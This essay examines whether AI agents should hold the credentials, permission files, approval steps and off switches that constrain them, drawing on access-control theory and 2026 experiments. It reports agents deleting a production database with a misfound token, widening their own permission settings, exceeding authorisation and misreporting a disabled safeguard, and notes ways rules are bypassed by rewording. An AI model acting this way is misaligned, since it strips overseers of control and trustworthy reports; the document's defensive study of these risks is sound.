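# Should AI Systems Hold the Credentials, Permissions and Off Switches That Constrain Them?

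## What are the keys to an AI system's oversight, and what does it mean to hold one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on other computer systems, such as by editing files, running commands, sending messages, or starting and stopping servers. The people responsible for an agent restrain it by giving it an account with limited rights, writing rules about what it may do, requiring a person's approval for risky steps, recording its actions, and making sure they can shut it down. Each restraint depends on a control that somebody holds, such as a password, the right to edit the rules file, or a button in an administration panel.

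An *oversight key* is any credential, permission or switch that lets its holder limit, watch, stop or release an AI system. The holder is usually the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits. But some agents already have access to keys that restrain them, sometimes because an operator gave them access to save time and sometimes because nobody noticed they had it. Operators have also begun to give certain keys to separate AI systems that supervise the agents. Whether an AI system should ever hold such a key depends a good deal on which key it is and on what "hold" means.

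### How an agent acts

Suppose a company that sells tickets online uses an agent to release new versions of its website. When a programmer finishes a change, the agent builds the new version and tests it on a private copy of the site, called the staging environment. If the tests pass, the agent moves the new version to production, the live site with the real customer database. All of this runs on servers the company rents from a cloud provider.

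A language model only produces text, so it cannot restart a server by itself. It has to write a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its details, which the software around the model carries out (Jha, Anand and colleagues, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026). This software is the *runtime* (some writers prefer "host" or "harness"). It passes the result back to the model, which writes its next call, and the loop runs until the task ends.

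When the model requests a release to production, the runtime first checks the request against its *permission rules*. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds. Allow rules let an action run, ask rules make the runtime pause for a person's confirmation, and deny rules block the action. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides even a very specific allow rule. The rules are binding because the runtime, an ordinary program, enforces them. (Security engineers call the ideal version of such a program a reference monitor. It checks every access and can't be altered by anything it checks.) A written instruction to leave production alone affects what the model attempts, but not what the runtime allows.

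Rules of this kind match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written another way. In Anthropic's own example, a rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. This is why there is a second barrier, the *sandbox*, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the model words it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the equivalent documentation for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask.

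The request then leaves the company's machines, and the cloud provider needs proof that the sender has a right to make it. A *credential* supplies that proof. The most common kind for agents is a *token*, a string of characters that typically works for whoever presents it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it is asking to do. They also point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different parties. So the phrase "the agent has a token" doesn't make clear which party holds the token.

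### Five kinds of key

The ticket company's first key is the cloud token, together with the power to issue and revoke tokens. An agent that holds the token can do whatever the cloud provider will accept from it, even if the company meant the token for a narrower purpose. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its coding agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging, searched the code, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and the backups stored with it, as Cyber Security News reported. The token was meant solely for managing web domains. If an agent can also issue tokens, revoking one is much less effective, since a second token may still work after the first is cancelled.

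Another key is the permission policy, which for the ticket company is a file of rules. It allows builds and staging tests, requires confirmation before a production release, and denies the deletion of databases. An agent that can edit the file can get around any of these rules, even without ill intent. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. The paper sorts settings by what they control: capability fields (what the agent may do), scope fields (where it may act and who may reach it) and gate fields (the enforcement mechanism itself). In its design, the agent may change only the capability fields.

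The power to approve individual actions is also a key. At the ticket company, an on-call engineer approves or rejects each production release. If the agent can answer its own approval prompts, the step remains in the procedure but no longer provides a second judgement. Having a different AI system answer them would still provide one, but how much that judgement is worth would have to be measured.

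Logs and backups don't block any action, but they count as keys because they let people see what an agent did and undo it. An agent that can rewrite the log or erase the backups can take those abilities away. PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old copy, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Its cloud provider, Railway, later restored the lost data from off-site backups. The recovery depended on where the backups were stored and didn't require anyone to reason about the agent's intentions.

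The last key is the off switch. In the example, it is a command that halts the agent's process and cancels its token. An agent that can trigger the command can stop itself, which is mostly harmless and occasionally useful. But if the agent can disable the command, or restart itself afterwards, the company's switch works only as long as the agent doesn't interfere.

### Custody, use and administration

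"Holding" a key runs together three separate powers. *Custody* is storing the key. *Use* is being able to invoke it. *Administration* is being able to change who may invoke it. For the deployment agent they come apart like this:

| Key | Custody | Use | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud token | The agent can read and copy the token's characters | The agent's requests go out with the token attached | The agent can create, widen or cancel tokens |
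| Permission file | The file sits on the agent's machine | The agent decides which rule fits a request | The agent can rewrite the rules |
| Approval step | The agent stores the secret that marks an action as approved | The agent can answer the prompt | The agent can change who answers, or which actions need an answer |
| Activity log | The log sits on a disk the agent controls | The agent can read the log or add entries | The agent can change what the log records and who may read it |
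| Off switch | The stop program runs on the agent's machine | The agent can trigger a stop | The agent can change who may trigger a stop |

Use without custody is common and fairly easy to arrange. The runtime can attach the token to an outgoing request after the model has written it, so that the agent releases new versions all day without ever seeing the characters, and cannot paste them anywhere else. The cloud version of Codex goes further with secrets: they are available while setup software prepares the environment, and the system removes them before the agent starts, which leaves the agent neither custody nor use. Custody without use also exists. An agent might store an encrypted backup for which it lacks the decryption key; it could lose the backup but not read it. (A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer, extends this sort of split to the machine's owner.)

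An arrangement in which someone can administer a key but not use it tends not to last. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a service that manages encryption keys for its customers. AWS's *Default key policy* distinguishes key users, who can encrypt and decrypt, from key administrators, who can manage a key but cannot encrypt or decrypt with it. According to the same page, administrators can change the policy to give themselves the permissions they lack. The separation still has some value, since an administrator must take an extra and visible step. But an administrator is at most one step away from using the key, while a user has no similar way to become an administrator.

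An agent can also gain administrative control that nobody decided to give it. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) observes that a runtime's settings often live in ordinary files, and an agent with a general file-editing tool can change them without any confirmation or check. The list of permissions on paper therefore does not reliably show who holds which keys. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose looking at *effective authority* instead, meaning what the agent can actually cause given its combined tools, credentials, network reach and enforced controls.

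### Restricting keys and releasing keys

A *restricting key* can only stop, deny, narrow or revoke, while a *releasing key* can grant, widen, resume, or switch a safeguard off. The deployment agent's ability to cancel its own token when the night's work is over would be a restricting key, and the ability to renew that token would be a releasing one. Mistakes with releasing keys usually do much more harm. Cancelling the token too early delays a software release until morning, but wrongly renewing it could lead to the loss of the customer database. This difference is probably the simplest reason to think that an AI system might safely hold some keys and not others.

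In practice, existing systems often bundle the power to restrict with the power to loosen. The AWS administrator's default permissions include both disabling and enabling a key, and both revoking and creating a grant, so an operator who wants to hand over only the restricting powers must write a narrower policy by hand. Hossain and Mahmud's safeguard blocks the agent from making any change to five of its six protected settings, because the tool cannot always determine whether a new value is narrower or wider than the old one. Some changes, such as replacing one approver's name with another, are neither.

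A restricting key can still do harm. Stopping a release halfway may leave the site broken. AWS administrators can by default schedule the deletion of an encryption key, which only removes access but can make the data it protected permanently unreadable. An agent that could revoke other people's tokens might lock out the engineers who supervise it. So a key counts as safely restricting only if it restricts the AI system and the overseers keep their own access.

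Asking for a permission is not the same as holding a key. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that fails for lack of a permission may draft the narrowest request that would fix the failure. An external mechanism must authorise the request before the agent gains anything, and some operations stay off limits whatever the agent requests.

### The default view, and the pressure on it

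Most current guidance starts from *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have the minimum access its task requires. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles and says that an agent's access should shrink and grow with its task, with explicit authorisation for any increase. For the deployment agent, that would mean staging access during the tests, production access for the minutes of the release, and no access in between. The companion report also recommends credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on, logs that reveal tampering, and stop mechanisms that the agent cannot touch. It finds that governance frameworks treat least privilege as a baseline requirement,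 though not yet as enforceable regulation.

On this view, an agent uses a few keys but administers none that constrain it. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and expressly excludes agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals. Those agents would seem to call for more caution. The report does not require every overseer to be human. It acknowledges that people cannot approve each step of a long chain of actions, and it includes AI-assisted oversight among the acceptable forms.

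That concession reflects how people now use agents. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, defined by what a person still approves. At level 3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps, and at level 4, only the finished result. At level 5, a person approves only the policy that governs the agent and any exceptions, so the permission file is almost the last key people hold. Agents also work unattended for longer. In Claude Code, the longest turns grew from 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, according to Latent Space, a newsletter summarising Anthropic's usage study. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes the Japanese company Rakuten building agents overnight with a later model, Claude Fable 5.

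Approving an agent's actions one by one is tedious, and people respond by loosening the controls. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted a user for approval. A sizable minority of those users had written rules allowing every command that begins with the word "python", which permits almost anything. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who switched off approvals for speed while their agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents later deleted production tables. The tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, and no data was lost, but nothing in the controls would have distinguished a scratch table from a vital one.

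OpenAI gave the approval key to a second AI agent, which reviews the first agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. Sessions with this setup stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

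## Why do security engineers keep a program's limits out of its reach?

The advice that an agent should not administer its own limits is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and a panel of specialists studied the obstacles. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that the panel worried mainly about insiders. An authorised user who could write programs might use one to modify the operating system, and so bypass or suspend the controls on him. The panel did not distinguish between such users by motive, because a planted spy and a disgruntled clerk required the same defence.

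### The reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a simple example of why a program must be unable to change either its limits or the mechanisms that protect them. Several programs share a computer's memory, and a hardware register holds two numbers that mark the range the running program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against these numbers, but the check would protect nothing if the program could load its own numbers into the register. The hardware therefore allows the register to be loaded only while a certain bit is on, and that bit is on only while a trusted supervisor program is running. To stop an ordinary program from turning on the bit and then loading the register, the hardware lets it turn on the bit only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at the same moment.

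Anderson's general version of this idea is the reference monitor, and he set three requirements for any mechanism that plays this role:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it for every access, including those by the operating system's own programs.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct.

The operating systems of the time were too large for anyone to check completely. They ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory. Anderson thought the tamper-proof condition was self-evident and gave it two sentences, but one of the machines he considered, the Burroughs 6700, had trouble meeting it. The 6700 restrained programs with descriptors, records of which memory each program was allowed to use, but left some of them where user programs could reach them. Anderson judged it very difficult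 to be sure that nobody had altered them.

Developers can easily build the Burroughs problem into an agent. Suppose the ticket company's runtime checks every request, and its code is short, correct and beyond the agent's reach, but the agent can edit the permission file. The runtime will enforce whatever the agent last wrote there, so the file no longer limits what the agent can do. Anderson expected the protected core of a system to include the programs that record and maintain people's authorisations. For the same reason, the tamper-proof part of an agent system must include the policy as well as the code that reads it.

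### Splitting a power between two holders

Somebody still has to be able to change the rules, and that person can make mistakes or be tricked. Saltzer and Schroeder's answer, which they credited to the computer scientist Roger Needham, was *separation of privilege*. A lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key, because different holders can keep the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens it. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes. Saltzer and Schroeder listed programs and organisations as possible holders alongside individuals, so the principle allows an AI system to hold one of the two keys. It gives no protection if the AI system can get both.

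In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson brought *separation of duties*, the accountants' version of this idea, into computer security. In commerce, one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so fraud requires collusion. Clark and Wilson's basic rule for software was that whoever certifies a procedure for handling data may not also run it. Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and to assign access rights accordingly. For example, NIST says that people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit logs.

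*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents. L3M is an open-source runtime from Amazon in which an agent may edit a build script, but only a person can approve it for running. The approval is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes the person read, so any later edit cancels the approval. At the ticket company, the agent could rework the release script every night but run only the versions the on-call engineer had read and approved, provided it had no other way to run the script.

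### Can this program ever gain that right?

That proviso is hard to check, because control over a rule can be indirect. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking about an imaginary user, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer, one has to find out whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that access, and so on.

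Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modeled this mathematically. In their model, *subjects*, such as running programs, act on *objects*, such as files. Every subject is also an object. The *access matrix* is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's *rights* over the object. *Commands* change the table. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they all do, carries out a fixed sequence of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or an object.

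A small matrix can represent the deployment agent's situation. The right *release* lets a subject put a new version on a site, *own* lets it rewrite the permission file, and *governs* records which sites the file covers. The file has its own row so that it can hold *governs*, a technique Harrison and colleagues used to model Unix files. The table omits the columns for the engineer and the agent because they are empty.

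| | Permission file | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | own | release | release |
| **Agent** | read | release | – |
| **Permission file** | – | governs | governs |

Let a single command change the matrix:

```
command PERMIT(editor, file, user, site)
  if own in (editor, file) and governs in (file, site)
  then enter release into (user, site)
end
```

In words, whoever owns a permission file can let anyone release to the sites it governs, themselves included.

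The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the present matrix, could enter a given right in a cell that lacks it. Here the engineer could give the agent production access. Almost any useful system would be unsafe if such grants counted, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. Without the engineer's row, nobody owns the permission file, so PERMIT can never run and the agent never gains the right to release to production.

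If someone has put the permission file in a folder the agent controls, the matrix differs in one cell, because the agent's entry for that file is *own*. The command PERMIT(Agent, Permission file, Agent, Production) then enters *release* in the cell that was empty, and the agent has production access in one step. An auditor checking only the Production column could not have distinguished this starting matrix from the previous one.

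A person can settle a matrix this small by eye, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can give the answer for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and adds others, and creates a new subject whenever the machine moves onto unused tape. A particular right then appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can answer the safety question for every protection system.

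This doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular system is safe, and some restricted classes of system do have a general method. One is the class in which every command performs a single primitive operation, as PERMIT does. If a leak is possible at all in such a system, the shortest run of commands leading up to it has at most

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

steps, where g is the number of kinds of right, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects. A checker can try every sequence up to that length. For the ticket company's matrix, with four kinds of right, three subjects and five objects, the limit is 97. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a flaw in the 1976 proof, which wrongly treated these systems as if rights only ever accumulated, and supplied a corrected one. (The ticket company has no command that removes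 anything, so its limit stands.)

Few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question answerable, but answering it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

A more practical approach is to fix the commands in advance. The *take-grant model* represents a system as a graph, with subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them, and permits only four kinds of change. A subject with the *take* right over something can acquire any right that thing has. A subject with the *grant* right over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new points and drop rights they hold. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a method for answering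 the safety question for such systems in time proportional to the size of the graph. If the deployment agent had the *take* right over a service that can release to production, the method would quickly show that the agent could acquire the right to release.

The drawback is that many real policies won't fit into four rules. Still, the contrast suggests that it helps operators greatly if the rules for changing the rules are few and fixed. An agent that can install plug-ins, write scripts and edit several settings files that affect one another is probably much closer to the general case than to Lipton and Snyder's.

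### Passing on less than one has

*Attenuation* is a fixed rule of this sort, which says that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. It matters for agents because they can start other agents. If the deployment agent could create a helper with production access, denying the agent that access would do little to restrict it.

L3M has attenuation built in, and Eisenach and colleagues proved parts of it mathematically. They wrote the runtime in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, so the theorems are about the code that runs. Each agent has a *grant*, a record with an entry for each kind of authority, such as which websites the agent may contact or whether it may start other agents. At start-up the runtime turns the grant into tokens that only one part of the code can create, and a tool can't use the network, for example, without the matching token. A web page that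 persuades the model to attempt something forbidden still can't supply the token for it.

When an agent asks to start a child, the runtime looks up the parent's grant in a ledger that agents cannot edit, and refuses the request if it is wider than the parent's grant on any entry. So at the moment of creation

grant(child) ≤ grant(parent),

where ≤ means "no wider on any entry". A separate theorem establishes that no agent issues a grant to itself.

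Eisenach and colleagues found that the inequality doesn't carry over from child to grandchild, so the first agent's grant alone doesn't bound the access of every agent below it. A child also receives access to its parent's own branches in the shared code repository, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Their theorem instead bounds each descendant's access by the first agent's grant plus the extra access the descendant picks up from its ancestors. This bound stops applying once a person changes a grant by hand, because nothing limits what a person may issue.

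The proofs also assume that the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, the version-control program Git, six small files of C code and the person who writes the first grant can be trusted. Checks during the software's build, rather than a theorem, prevent an agent from forging a token. Each theorem covers one check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue but do not prove that the checks together confine a whole session. The operator also has to withhold a permission called *wild*, which gives an agent a command line with no sandbox. An agent with *wild* could reach its own grant file and the ledger with one command, and only a review step could stop it.

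An agent assigned to improve L3M could also weaken the specification and still pass every check. The software won't build if the agent's code changes break a theorem, but it will if the agent rewrites the theorem too. This is the same problem as with the permission file. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must hold the specification.

They also measured how much narrow authority lowers an agent's success rate, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 solved 27.0% of the tasks within three attempts when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had bounded in advance. It solved 41.7% when it also had a command line, without review, and 59.5% when it ran in Claude Code with every permission check bypassed. L3M was an untuned first version, which probably explains some of its shortfall. The drop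 from 41.7% to 27.0% comes from taking away the command line. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of keeping an agent's grant out of its reach. I expect that restriction to lower the success rate much less, since few tasks require an agent to rewrite its own permissions.

### How far the argument reaches

All of this concerns what a program could do. To call a matrix unsafe is to claim that a route to the right exists, with no estimate of how likely the agent is to take it, and Harrison and colleagues themselves remarked that leaks are not necessarily bad. So the argument establishes that limits an agent can edit guarantee nothing. It doesn't establish that the agent will misuse them, which is a matter for experiment. (Models such as the off-switch game, which ask whether a machine would want to let people stop it, need assumptions about the machine's goals that access-control theory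 does without.)

An analyst who removes the reliable subjects is deciding whom to trust. Deleting the engineer's row assumes that she won't hand out production access carelessly. Someone who trusted the agent equally could delete its row too, and the analysis would then no longer cover the agent's ownership of the permission file. The 1976 framework therefore doesn't forbid an agent from holding its own policy, but it shows how much trust that takes. An engineer might be trusted because she has done good work for years and could lose her job. Trust in an agent would have to rest mostly on testing, and a planted instruction in a bug report can change what the agent does after the tests are over. L3M's design assumes that such an attack succeeds and focuses on what the agent could then do.

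The argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted some limits that users couldn't loosen, mainly because companies ran complicated programs from outside suppliers and couldn't afford to audit them all. This worried them more than malicious staff did. A language model is a more extreme case of a program that its users can't audit.

The argument has much less force against keys that only restrict. A command in the matrix model can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent, so deleting one of the agent's rights never gives it a new way to gain access. The agent could therefore hold a command that only deletes its own rights without risking a leak. Real permission files, however, contain deny rules, and an agent that deletes one gains access that the rule blocked.

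If an agent can't change its own limits, somebody else can. Saltzer and Schroeder compared two ways of deciding who that is. Under *self control*, each file's access list names the people who may change that list. If the only such person falls ill, a colleague who urgently needs the file may have no way to get it. Under *hierarchical control*, a higher list determines who may change each list, and whoever administers the top list can give himself access to everything below it. Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing checks how he uses this power, whereas a police officer needs a warrant to search a house. They suggested that the system might log any change of access, delay it by a day, or hold it until a second party asks for the same change.

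L3M also depends on a person to write the first grant, and its theorems can't ensure that the grant is wise. If an operator gives one agent both the company's private source code and access to any website, L3M will allow the agent to leak the code. Keeping the permission file away from the deployment agent likewise means that the company has to trust the engineer who edits it. She will usually be more trustworthy than the agent, but engineers also loosen rules when they get tired of approval prompts.

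## What do AI agents do when they can edit their own limits?

A permission file that an agent can edit guarantees nothing, but how often an agent would loosen it is a separate question. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) gave language models a tool for editing their own settings, sent them ordinary requests, and counted how often the models rewrote a setting that limits them. They report the results in *What May an Agent Change About Itself?*, the current version of their paper about the agent that gave itself a writable folder.

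### The tool and the protected settings

The researchers ran the experiment on their own runtime. A single file, the manifest, describes each agent's tools, memory, schedules and message channels, and the model has two tools for working with it. `config_read` lists the settings the agent may change. `config_set` changes a setting without asking the user to confirm, and the change takes effect when the agent next starts. Every agent gets both tools by default, even one with no access to files or a command line, because agents had performed worse when they couldn't name a setting they were missing.

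Removing the tool would therefore have a drawback, so Hossain and Mahmud kept it and added a check inside `config_set`, which they call a *containment floor*. The check blocks changes to the scope and gate fields, which set the agent's reach and enforce its limits. The agent may still change capability fields when asked, for example to switch on a tool.

The floor rejects these changes even when the agent's owner asks for them in conversation, because the text doesn't prove who typed it. For example, if the agent could extend the list of people who may message it, a stranger's message could persuade it to add the stranger. An owner who wants wider limits has to edit the file by hand.

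### The requests

The eighteen requests fall into three groups of six. In the *direct* requests, the user names the change. In the *indirect* requests, the user asks for an outcome without mentioning a setting, but the shortest way to achieve it is to edit a protected field. The *controls* ask for legitimate capability changes that should succeed, to check whether a safeguard blocks too much. Every request includes a statement that the agent may change its settings.

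The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off. The paper calls it a frontier model, though OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Luna as the cheapest of three tiers. Luna went through most versions of the experiment six times, giving twelve cases for each protected field, six direct and six indirect. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, went through the experiment once.

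| Protected field | Class | What it controls | Indirect request | Luna's saved changes without protection, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Scope | Folders the agent's file tools may write to | Create a file in the home directory | 1 |
| `allowFrom` | Scope | Who may send the agent messages | Let a named colleague message the agent | 0 |
| `server.host` | Scope | The network address where the agent accepts requests | Let a laptop on the same wifi call the agent | 10 |
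| `server.tokenEnv` | Scope | Where the runtime finds the token that callers must present | Use the token variable from a secrets manager | 4 |
| `policy.deny` | Gate | Commands the agent may not run | Stop saying that a command is denied | 4 |
| `untrusted.onMutate` | Gate | Whether the agent may write after reading untrusted content | Stop refusing to save notes after reading a page | 6 |

For each case, Hossain and Mahmud recorded separately whether the model attempted a protected write and whether a protected value was in the file afterwards. A safeguard can have a perfect record because it blocked every attempt or because there were no attempts. The safety test that came with their runtime had a perfect record for the second reason. It used six hostile web pages, and no model attempted a harmful write in any of three runs, so the test gave no evidence that the safeguard worked.

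### The wifi request

In one indirect request, the owner wants to call the agent's API (the interface other programs use to send it requests) from a laptop on the same wifi. The API normally listens on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The most direct way for the model to fulfill the request is to use `config_set` to change `server.host` to an address that other machines can reach.

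Without the floor, the tool saves the new address, and from the next start the API is open to the local network, not only to the owner's laptop. Luna made this change in five of six passes. With the floor, the tool rejects the change and leaves the file unchanged. In one of these runs, Luna switched the API on at its original address and told the user that it couldn't make the API reachable from the network from within a conversation.

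The owner had asked for access from another machine and had said that the agent could change its settings, so it would be unfair to call the agent disobedient for saving the change. But the owner hadn't asked to open the API to the rest of the network, and may not have realised that the request would do so.

### Compliance without initiative

With no protection in place, Luna saved a protected value on 25 of 72 direct and indirect requests, and Llama did so on 7 of 12. Hossain and Mahmud call this compliance rather than initiative, and their evidence supports that reading. Every indirect write did what the user had literally asked for. In preliminary runs where the request gave no permission to change settings, the model replied that it couldn't create files with its tools and did not change its settings. The folder incident that prompted the study did not recur in 24 passes of the file request.

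The rate of 25 in 72 does not estimate how often agents loosen their limits in everyday use, because the study chose requests for which a protected field was the shortest route. The wifi request alone produced five of the eight indirect writes. There were only six wordings of each type, and repeated passes of one wording were likely to turn out alike, so a different set of requests could easily have given a much higher or lower rate. But the experiment does establish that a vague permission and a limit that is in the way are enough for an agent to widen its own limits, without an attacker or any goal of its own.

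Broader benchmarks found similar behaviour. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents, each with a definition of what the agent was authorised to do. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of delegated tasks, over 6,864 runs. Benign pressures caused more of these breaches than malicious instructions planted in the agent's inputs. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference, so turning on Luna's reasoning might not have helped much. *OverAct* (2026) tested seven models on privacy-sensitive requests, in more than 90,000 runs, and found that agents widely used tools that the requests did not require.

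### Forbidding it in words

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to change the protected settings. Hossain and Mahmud tried one prompt that named the six forbidden fields, one that described the six forbidden effects (such as a wider network reach) without naming any field, and one that combined the two. The table gives Luna's results. The last row shows its results with the floor in place and tool descriptions that never mention the floor.

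| Protection | Indirect requests with a protected value saved | Direct requests with a protected value saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts, one run only | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Floor | 0 of 36 (3 attempted) | 0 of 36 (23 attempted) |

The paper suggests that a written prohibition blocks requests that use its own wording but misses requests that reach the same result in other words. For example, a user can ask for access over wifi without naming `server.host`, or ask for a new value of `server.host` without mentioning network reach. Combining the prompts reduced the problem, but four cases remained. In one of them, Luna switched off the safeguard on writing after untrusted content, then told the user that it couldn't do so.

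The results varied by field. The wifi request produced five writes to `server.host` with no prompt and none under the prompt that listed field names, so here the prohibition worked even though the request and the prompt used different words. The indirect total stayed about the same because writes to other fields increased. The secrets-manager request led to a protected write in all six passes, and Luna changed the list of permitted senders twice with the prompt but never without it. Naming a field may have made the model more likely to change it, though chance could explain changes this small. A written prohibition seems to have gaps that its author can't easily predict.

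Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that wording also affected how agents handled harmless chores such as tidying a folder. They gave agents two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. On the scenarios they compared, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without this statement and in none with it. They argue that the agent was matching the declared text instead of working out the limits for itself. If so, written limits can be very effective in the cases they spell out but much weaker in cases their author didn't foresee.

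Even a rule that covers the exact case doesn't stop every model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that an explicit rule completely stopped two models from bypassing file permissions, but a third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs.

Models can also interpret the same rule differently. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rules file. One rule was to implement exactly what each task specified, and another was to add a safeguard against repeated requests wherever a request might be retried. Three agents followed the task. Codex added the safeguard to parts of the program where the task hadn't specified it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex's reading of the rules was defensible, and Dhuri had not planned the conflict between them.

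Stricter instructions can make an agent refuse permissions it needs. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied agents that operate phones and answer the permission pop-ups themselves. A short instruction to check whether the task needs the permission substantially reduced unnecessary grants by the more permissive models, but it also led two models to grant fewer necessary permissions. A more detailed instruction almost eliminated unnecessary grants but also greatly reduced necessary ones.

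Information may partly substitute for prohibitions. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced how often agents chose needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed that choice until the agent had tried the standard tools.

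### Checking the write itself

With the floor in place, the two models attempted a protected write in 65 of 167 cases, and the tool saved none. This follows from the code, which never saves a rejected write, but the 65 attempts show that the models did test the floor. The floor also didn't noticeably obstruct legitimate changes, since Luna completed 22 of 35 controls with it and 21 of 36 without any protection.

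Hossain and Mahmud also ran a one-pass pilot on two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without protection, Haiku saved a protected value in 5 of 11 cases and Sonnet in 8 of 11. With the floor, Haiku attempted 7 protected writes in 12 cases and Sonnet attempted 8 in 12, but neither saved any. Sonnet made a protected change on four of five indirect requests, a much higher rate than Luna's, though five cases are too few to rank models. This may be because a more capable model is better at finding the setting that gets the user what they want. Llama sometimes failed to find it, and twice wrote to a setting that didn't exist.

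Agents tried to cross a boundary much less often in Dhuri's study than in Hossain and Mahmud's. An ordinary program stood between three coding agents and a mock service to block forbidden requests. Agents sent such requests in only 5 of 90 steps, all by OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the program blocked every one. The difference between the studies is probably largely due to the prompts, since Hossain and Mahmud's gave agents permission to change settings and led them towards a protected one. Dhuri's study can't show how well the rules file would have worked alone, because a script error put the program in place both with and without the file in all three tests that used the service.

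The floor checks the write itself, so the wording of the request doesn't affect the result. Hossain and Mahmud tried to bypass it by rewording direct requests, hiding a protected field inside a larger block of settings, and following a refusal with a message that called the refusal unacceptable. Without protection, Luna saved a protected value in 31 of 51 such cases. With the floor, Luna attempted a protected write in 33 of 98 cases and saved none.

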